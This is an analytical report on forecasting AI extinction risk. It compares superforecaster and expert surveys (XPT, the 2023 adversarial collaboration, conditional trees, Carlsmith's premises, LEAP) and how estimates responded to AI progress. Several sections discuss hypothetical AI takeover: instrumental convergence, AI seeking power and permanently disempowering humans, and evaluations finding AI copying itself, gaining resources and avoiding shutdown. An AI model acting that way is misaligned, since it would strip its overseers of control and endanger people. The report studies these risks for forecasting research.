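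The formula also has to hold only for each consistent forecaster, and may fail for a group's medians. Ana and Ben from the earlier example both thought extinction impossible without very powerful AI. Ana gave such AI a 4% chance and extinction a 10% chance if it came, while Ben's figures were 80% and 0.5%, so both put the overall risk at 0.4%. If a third forecaster, Carla, also sees no risk without such AI and gives figures of 13% and 1%, her overall risk is 0.13%. The group's median risk is then 0.4%, but multiplying its median figures, 13% and 1%, gives only 0.13%.

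The three people's overall estimates are 0.4%, 0.4% and 0.13%, so the median is 0.4%. Their median chance of powerful AI is 13%, and their median risk of extinction if it arrives is 1%. Putting these medians into the formula gives a 0.31% risk of extinction without powerful AI, although all three put that risk at zero.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, had a similar difficulty when they collected conditional forecasts of AI extinction. They warn that a group's average changes can be quite different from the results calculated for each person separately. For this reason, the XPT figure of 0.11% without AGI could be inaccurate, as could the middle rows of the table that depend on it.

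The bottom row is more reliable because it doesn't need a formula. If every superforecaster became certain of AGI by 2070 and kept the same conditional estimate, the new median would be the median of those conditional estimates, which is 1%.

But their conditional estimate might change too. AGI "by 2070" could mean 2030 or 2069, and an earlier arrival leaves more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. The superforecasters' estimate given AGI rose from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, or about 0.02 percentage points for each additional year. If they had pictured AGI arriving around 2060 and now expect it in 2035, the extra 25 years would add about half a point at that rate, for a total of about 1.5%.

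An early arrival could also leave less time to make AI safe. Hadshar reports that XPT participants argued that safety research was progressing more slowly than AI, and that a sudden jump in abilities might allow only a few attempts to get safety right. A forecaster who accepts these arguments should raise P(X|A) as well as P(A), which could push the total well above 1%.

Fast progress can also lower risk estimates, by making people take the danger seriously. During the 2023 follow-up, six of the 11 participants who were concerned about AI lowered their estimates of existential catastrophe. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, three of the six said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from the public and policymakers after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%.

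## What the skeptics said their low estimates rested on

The closing survey doesn't show why the superforecasters' estimates would have risen so little if AGI arrived. The best evidence is what skeptics wrote in 2022 and 2023, before most of the benchmark results were in. Many of them expected slow progress, but they also thought that even very capable AI would take a long time to gain power over people, probably wouldn't want to kill them, and would find it hard to kill everyone even if it wanted to.

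### The arguments in the tournament

Each XPT team summarized its members' main arguments, and Hadshar lists 13 that teams gave for thinking an AI disaster unlikely. Only three are about whether advanced AI would arrive in time: current methods might need new breakthroughs, people might attack weaknesses in AI systems, and earlier predictions of advanced AI had often failed. The other ten could still hold if advanced AI arrived early. For example, some participants expected governments to regulate AI successfully, and others thought an AI might look for resources in space rather than on Earth.

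Counting arguments doesn't show how much each one mattered. Timing was one of the two central topics in the discussions. One team reasoned that a catastrophe would probably require AGI, which many experts thought current methods could not produce.

The other central topic was how an AI could kill so many people. The XPT defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, and one team called the difficulty of killing that many people perhaps the most common argument against extinction. Another noted that the world's uncontacted tribes alone have about 10,000 members. A third compared people in remote places to raccoons, arguing that they would pose too little threat to an AI to be worth hunting down.

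This argument can explain why the superforecasters thought extinction (median 0.38%) much less likely than catastrophe (2.13%), but not why they thought catastrophe unlikely too, since an AI could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching any remote villages.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, gave more weight to expectations of slow AI progress in explaining the low estimates. He wrote in July 2023 that many superforecasters suspected the recent advances were the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had the most success with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causal reasoning, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable.

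After months of discussion, participants still disagreed widely about whether AI would have a big impact this century. McCluskey, one of the participants, guessed that about half of this disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become. This was only one person's guess, and it concerned AI's impact in general rather than extinction. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions to settle points like this. Rosenberg and colleagues quote him admitting he was "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022", so some skeptics may never have heard a good case for fast progress.

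McCluskey's guess seems to conflict with the closing survey, in which differing estimates of the chance of AGI by 2070 explained less than 4% of the gap in extinction estimates. But two people can agree on when AI will match humans at most work and still disagree about whether it will be powerful enough to take over the world. The 2023 follow-up to the XPT found this kind of disagreement.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

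Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and what evidence would change their minds. They recruited 11 skeptics who had put the risk of human extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

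The two groups worked together for eight weeks. The skeptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group and tried to summarise that person's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

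They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. These were the results:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
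| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typo. The group's small increase was therefore not a general shift towards the other side.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments in much the same terms the other group used, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. When asked for the best arguments for concern, several skeptics mentioned the speed of recent progress. One wrote that AI had "recently progressed much faster than expected" and that there was reason to expect this to continue.

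GPT-4 had come out weeks before the study began. These skeptics had therefore seen AI beat expectations, and some acknowledged it, but their median estimate of the risk hardly changed. This is good evidence about these 11 people but weaker evidence about superforecasters in general, because the organisers had chosen people with low estimates who could defend them well.

### Powerful AI this century, but human control for centuries

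The organisers also asked about "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The skeptics gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%. The skeptics therefore did not base their low estimates on doubt that AI would surpass people at most intellectual work this century.

The groups disagreed about when, if ever, AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

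The skeptics gave several reasons for this long delay:

- AI might still be unable to do a few important tasks, just as self-driving cars had struggled with unusual situations.
- Controlling resources in the physical world would require capable robots, which might take much longer to develop than intellectual skills.
- AI might run out of useful training data before it could compete with humans at everything.
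- People might decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The skeptics put the chance of this by 2100 at 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

These reasons only partly explain a delay of several centuries. The organisers based them on participants' written comments and three follow-up calls. The Forecasting Research Institute listed the gap between the skeptics' two dates as a question for further research.

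The skeptics also expected many of AI's dangers to come later. The organisers asked about a group of bad outcomes that included extinction, a fall of more than half in the human population, and very low human well-being. The groups' medians were:

| When a bad outcome happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
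| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median. The two groups gave similar chances of avoiding all these outcomes over the next thousand years. One skeptic said in a video call that their "view of AI x-risk would be substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

The skeptics did assume slow progress, but mainly in AI gaining power over people rather than in AI learning to do intellectual work. A skeptic whose forecast for AI replacing humans as the dominant force moved from 2450 to 2060 would have good reason to move some of the risk they had placed after 2100 into this century. High scores on mathematics tests are much weaker evidence for such a change, because these skeptics already expected AI to be very good at mathematics by 2100.

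### Would AI want to kill everyone?

The two groups disagreed most about extinction caused by AI itself. The concerned group put the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the skeptics put it at 0.02%. For extinction as an unintended side effect of an AI's actions, the medians were 3% and 0.01%. On most of the other outcomes in the survey, such as a large fall in well-being, the groups' medians differed by less than a factor of ten.

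Much of this disagreement was about what goals AI systems would have. The concerned participants relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. An AI might then kill people without wanting to harm them, because they could get in its way or it had another use for the resources they live on.

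The skeptics replied that a superintelligent AI might seek human extinction, but that nobody had shown this was likely. They thought that goals requiring everyone's death were a small fraction of the goals an AI might have, that violence takes resources and is risky for whoever uses it, and that AI trained on human data would probably pick up human values. One put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that other skeptics would find this too high. Another pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to kill every cockroach on Earth.

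Faster progress does not directly refute any of these arguments, but it could weaken some of them, for instance if AI systems turn out to seek power once they are capable enough.

The difficulty of killing everyone also contributed to the skeptics' low estimates, but less than the XPT discussions might suggest. The organisers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1%, about ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe. But the concerned group's median was 32%, so most of the disagreement remained even when the question didn't require AI to kill everyone.

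These arguments reflected different ways of thinking about the future. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly and were wary of theories with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, especially humans, have often driven others to extinction. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, whereas a skeptic can point out that it has never happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

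### Measuring what would change a skeptic's mind

The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers might change people's estimates of AI risk. They turned the most promising ideas into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030, and ranked them by value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. A question scores well if its answer could substantially change the person's estimate and the person isn't already nearly certain what the answer will be.

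Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 1%. This person thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the person's estimate will rise to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will fall to 0.41%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average out to the current one:

0.20 × 3.37% + 0.80 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

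To turn this into a score, start with a standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p*:

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

H is zero when the person is certain and highest when *p* is 50%. The value of information is the current H minus the average H after learning the answer. In the example, the answer removes about 9.5% of the skeptic's uncertainty on average. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove 100%.

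Half of the skeptics had a best question that was at least this informative, but they disagreed about which question it was. The best question for the skeptics as a group removed only 1.15% of the median skeptic's uncertainty.

Low value-of-information scores partly result from low starting estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be higher than 0.1%. A question can also score badly just because the skeptic thinks the event is very unlikely. Skeptics' conditional estimates are more useful than the value of information for predicting what they would do once an event had happened.

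### Capabilities and dangerous behaviour

These are the skeptics' median answers for some of the events. Every question except the one on economic growth was about the period up to 2030.

| Event | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the study's coding milestone | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
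| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 2% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% |

Success at coding or mathematics would barely have changed the skeptics' estimates, but evidence of dangerous behaviour would have changed them much more. Their median would rise about tenfold if METR, which tests whether advanced AI systems could be catastrophically dangerous, or a similar group found the three abilities in the table.

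That tenfold rise may be misleading. Participants answered the question about evaluators twice, once in about ten minutes and once after about an hour's work. In the quick version, the skeptics' median estimate assuming the event happened was only 0.25%. The published figures for individual skeptics also show small changes. One would have gone from 0.20% to 0.22%, and another from 1.10% to 1.30%. A third objected that an AI might have these abilities "only barely", and that the discovery would probably lead people to improve safeguards.

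This question was also expected to bring the two groups closer together than any other, but mostly because the concerned group would become less worried if evaluators found nothing by 2030. Both groups thought a positive finding was unlikely.

Five skeptics thought that economic growth of more than 15% in a year would make a catastrophe more likely, two thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Such growth would suggest that AI had become very powerful, but also that people could control it well enough to use it productively.

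The skeptics saw some connection between the pace of progress and risk. If worldwide corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, their median estimate would halve to 0.05%. The question they found most informative was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more by 2030. If so, their own median would be 1%. This suggests that they trusted other superforecasters, but it doesn't show what evidence would persuade those superforecasters.

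### The conditional-trees study

A second study by the same institute also found that visible harm mattered more to superforecasters than most capability milestones. From May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They asked what would shift the estimate first and what might follow, to build a branching diagram called a conditional tree. The researchers turned the responses into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much the answer to each would change their estimates.

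The most informative question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. On average, its answer removed 6.34% of a superforecaster's uncertainty. The second most informative question, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would take away people's rights or property on a large scale by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. By comparison, the figure for a popular question on a forecasting site about machines matching human intelligence was 0.14%.

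The third most informative question was about revenue from deep learning, the method behind modern AI, so these superforecasters did pay attention to AI's growth. They may have seen commercial success as better evidence of AI's importance than success on a test.

The experts were more interested than the superforecasters in whether researchers had managed to align AI, meaning to make it pursue the goals people intend. The study can't show whether this difference comes from forecasting skill or from existing opinions, because the experts were all very worried about AI and the superforecasters were all relatively skeptical. The exact scores also aren't very reliable, since they come from only eight people making quick judgements about unlikely events.

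### Carlsmith's argument, one premise at a time

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had broken the case for AI risk into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. This breakdown makes it easier to see where a low estimate comes from. His argument is about AI systems that can outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand how to gain power.

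Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, asked superforecasters to do the same. They first worked alone, then discussed their forecasts as a team, and made final updates in May 2023:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
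| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause great harm, such as over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. They expected such AI to be possible, useful and hard to make safe. Their low overall estimate came from the last three premises, especially their doubt that a harmful AI could permanently take power from humanity.

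Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5% for Carlsmith and 0.2% for the superforecasters. If the superforecasters had become certain that such AI would be possible by 2070, their estimate would have risen only to 0.26%. If they had instead accepted Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, their estimate would have risen to 1.7%.

Multiplying medians is unreliable here too, and the superforecasters' overall median was actually 1%. Being certain of the first premise would raise that 1% to about 1.25%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

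Part of the low total may also reflect values rather than predictions. Carlsmith considered the last premise largely a matter of philosophy, and a forecaster could expect AI to permanently take control from people and still not call it a catastrophe. Splitting an argument into many premises can also lower the total if people forget to assume the earlier premises are true when estimating each later one.

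On a separate question, the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, three times the median in the XPT's closing survey. This shows that a group of superforecasters could expect much faster progress than the XPT group had and still put the risk at about 1%. It doesn't show that individuals had changed their minds, because the definitions and groups may have differed.

### What these answers predicted

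According to their own answers, skeptics should have changed their risk estimates very little if they saw AI do better than expected on tests but saw no dangerous behaviour. The 2023 skeptics expected a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% at most if AI solved novel mathematics problems. Evidence that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown might have raised their median to 1%, or to much less if the quick version of the question was more reliable.

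AI progress gave the XPT superforecasters more reason to raise their extinction estimates than it gave the 2023 skeptics. Most of the superforecasters had given AGI by 2070 a low probability, and becoming certain of it would have raised their median extinction estimate to 1%. The 2023 skeptics already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, so news that it was coming would have surprised them less. For either group, raising the estimate to 5% or 10% after good benchmark results alone would have been a much bigger change than they had predicted.

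These predictions could be wrong, since people may not know how they will react to something they consider unlikely. Skeptics in the 2023 study were also asked about each event separately, not about what they would think if AI passed the coding milestone, solved new mathematics problems and began improving its own software within a few years. Several such surprises together could change their views more than the separate answers suggest.

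## Whether forecasters now expect faster AI progress

Superforecasters in 2026 seem to expect faster AI progress than the XPT's superforecasters did in 2022. On one well-defined question about software tasks, they expect faster progress than experts do. There is less evidence that individuals have changed their minds. The best comparison of the same people over time covers only nine months, and most of them moved by less than one level on a ten-level scale.

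### The starting point in 2022

The XPT's superforecasters had given only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that Cotra's model, with their forecasts as inputs, gives only a 3% chance that developers could obtain enough computing power for transformative AI by 2030.

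The "advanced AI" that they expected in 2060 had to be a single system that could do four things:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell it apart from a human
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind employers set in job interviews
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

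In June 2025 the Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that it plans to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers, a wider range of professions than the XPT's "AI experts".

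Each survey has five or six questions. The organisers pay experts about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, with extra prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

People with strong opinions about AI may be more willing to join such a panel. In the first survey, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies were underrepresented. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the experts' results to match the people they had invited, and the main findings hardly changed. They did not adjust the superforecasters' results in this way.

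Superforecasters and experts mostly agreed about AI progress. Their answers were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts that Murphy and colleagues compared. Superforecasters predicted less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. For example, the median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to earn 45% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

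### The same people nine months later

In Wave 8 of the survey, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

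A matched panel of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. These are the average levels they expected, along with the public's:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which roughly halved the gap between them. The level that superforecasters most often considered likeliest rose from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026.

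Among participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one, so the changes partly cancel out in the averages. Nine months of rapid progress would lead few people to expect AI to matter much less, so some of those changes may just be people answering a vague question differently the second time.

The experts' rise also did not come mainly from the top of the scale. The chance they gave of AI reaching level 9 or 10 went from 32% in the first survey to 35% in Wave 8. These figures cover everyone who answered each survey, not the matched panel, but they suggest that experts mostly became more confident that AI would be like electricity.

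The question is an imperfect measure of expected progress. Someone could give a higher answer because they think AI is improving faster or because they think people are adopting it faster, and a high answer could reflect great benefits or great harm. Panelists can also see each other's answers once the Institute publishes them, so some superforecasters may have moved towards the experts out of respect for their views.

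The comparison also starts in summer 2025, after AI had already beaten the XPT forecasts for MATH and MMLU. A superforecaster who changed their mind when GPT-4 came out in 2023 would show no change in it.

### Why the AGI dates cannot be compared directly

In Wave 8, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Experts also gave 80%. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year is 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

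It would be easy to compare 2047 with the 2060 forecast from the XPT and conclude that superforecasters had moved their date forward by 13 years. But the questions had different definitions:

| Survey | What has to happen | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, about 20% by 2050, about 75% by 2100 |
| XPT, 2022 | One system passes the four tests of advanced AI | 50% by 2060 |
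| XPT closing survey, 2022–23 | Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as much | 13% by 2070 |
| LEAP Wave 8, 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI system meets LEAP's definition of AGI | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2047 if it happens |

LEAP's definition requires a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

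The closing survey's definition included physical work, which would require capable robots. Someone could therefore expect LEAP's kind of AGI by 2047 and still doubt that AI will replace all human labour by 2070. An AI might pass all four of the XPT's tests without being able to do an accountant's job, or be an excellent accountant without having learned an Atari game.

The 2047 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which superforecasters thought only 80% likely, so the date by which they give AGI an overall 50% chance must be later. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). If AGI arrives before 2100, the experts give a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065, so they would reach 62.5% around 2057, about seven years after their 50% date. If the superforecasters' answers are spread out similarly, their overall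 median is around 2055, only about five years earlier than the XPT's 2060.

Five years could understate the change, though, because LEAP's definition is probably harder to satisfy than the four tests. A rough comparison with the Bostrom question suggests a larger shift. Superforecasters in 2022 gave about a 20% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. Those in 2026 gave roughly a 40% chance that most of the panel would affirm it by 2047, which is half of the 80% they gave for the whole century. The 2022 figure for the whole century was similar, at about 75%. If the two questions are even roughly comparable, superforecasters now expect AGI sooner but are only slightly more confident that it will come this century.

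Even this can't show that anyone changed their mind, because the organisers recruited the two groups of superforecasters separately.

### Eight-hour software tasks

METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. In Wave 8, the Institute also asked a question with a much clearer answer, which was when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

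In the XPT, superforecasters expected slower progress than AI experts did on all four AI benchmark questions. Here they expected faster progress than the experts did, which is good evidence that superforecasters as a group no longer assume AI will improve slowly on tests of this kind.

But neither group expected the current pace to last. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Superforecasters therefore seem to have expected progress to slow slightly after 2026. Experts, who forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, seem to have expected it to slow sharply.

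Even the forecast for 2026 soon looked cautious. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was just short of both groups' forecasts for the end of the year, which was more than seven months away.

Superforecasters have also seen AI improve at forecasting. In Wave 5 the Institute asked when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to descriptions of their answers as "bullish". De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported the Institute's July 2026 announcement that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete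 with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

### Forecasters who came close in 2025

Some people have forecast AI benchmarks fairly well. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
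|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on OSWorld and especially Cybench. Some had expected AI companies not to publicize high cybersecurity scores, because these might attract scrutiny.

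These forecasters were not risk skeptics. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters thought such machines had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their success shows only that people who expected fast progress could predict it a year ahead, so it isn't evidence that skeptics had learned to do the same.

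It also gives little support to the shortest timelines. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

Even this unusually bullish group underestimated some developments. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

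### New forecasts that AI has already overtaken

LEAP's experts have underestimated some AI progress, as forecasters did in 2022. In November and December 2025, they predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

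The result was less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. A commenter on the Institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while earlier models had together solved three. Still, AI passed the median forecast for five years ahead within weeks. Superforecasters disagreed widely, and a quarter of them had predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

A more important forecast was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them when LEAP's organisers surveyed experts between August 18 and September 15, 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter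 gave less than 30%.

In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, the Millennium Prize Problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The experts had thought such a result more likely than not, but it came 14 years before the forecast's deadline.

A rough calculation shows how surprising the timing was. Suppose an expert gave a 60% chance by the end of 2040 and thought that a problem still unsolved had the same chance of being solved each year. That chance would be about 6% a year, or 7% by the end of November 2026. For an expert who gave 30% by 2040, the chance by the end of November 2026 would be about 3%. Anyone who expected AI to keep getting better at mathematics would have put more of the probability on later years and even less on 2026.

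In their written reasons, experts who gave high chances often cited a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Others answered that the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute thought AI was very far from saying anything serious about them. One mathematician argued that gold medals at the Olympiad meant little, because contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, while a Millennium Prize Problem can take a whole career.

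This was a stronger version of the 2022 objection that doing well on tests is not the same as general intelligence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely answers it for mathematics, but is much weaker evidence about whether AI can run a company or repair a boiler.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP also has a question about AI progress as a whole. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the slow scenario as one where AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks.

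Even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. A commenter on a critique of the survey thought this much progress by 2030 very unlikely, and noted that the Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Calling this scenario "slow" might have made participants think that faster progress was normal.

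The organisers asked which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Someone who expected AI to stop improving would have given the same answer as someone who expected robots in kitchens. Progress could also be uneven. If superforecasters are right about eight-hour tasks, AI may surpass the slow scenario's software milestone by 2028 even if robots still can't load a dishwasher in 2030.

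The organisers asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, and AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* repeated this as "23% odds". The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that the organisers' question is different from asking how likely each scenario is.

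Suppose a participant gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, they expect 15% to choose it anyway. The average share they should expect is:

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%

A participant could answer "about 23%" while believing that rapid progress is only 10% likely. Another might give the same answer because they think it is 23% likely and trust the panel to judge correctly.

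The Institute corrected its report, which now presents 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question by arguing that the organisers can score answers against the panel's vote in 2030, but could not score direct estimates of the chance of rapid progress because people may disagree about which scenario came true. Titotal agreed that the question was useful but recommended also asking for the probability directly. The correction doesn't entirely solve the problem, because at least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability. The 23% figure is therefore a poor measure of how likely experts think rapid progress is.

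The Institute did not report new AGI dates in its next two waves, and the Wave 8 forecasts predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by about six months. In Wave 10, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, it asked participants to assume slow or rapid progress and predict the benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, even assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Even 10% is well short of the 15% growth in the world economy that the XPT had used to define transformative AI. Experts could therefore expect AI to match the best humans soon and still doubt that the economy will change as fast as the technology.

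## Whether forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe rose

Surveys since 2022 show no clear rise in forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters' later medians for extinction or existential catastrophe are all 1% or lower, and the latest expert median for AI catastrophe is less than half the XPT's. But almost all of these figures come from different people or different questions, so they can't show whether anyone's estimate changed.

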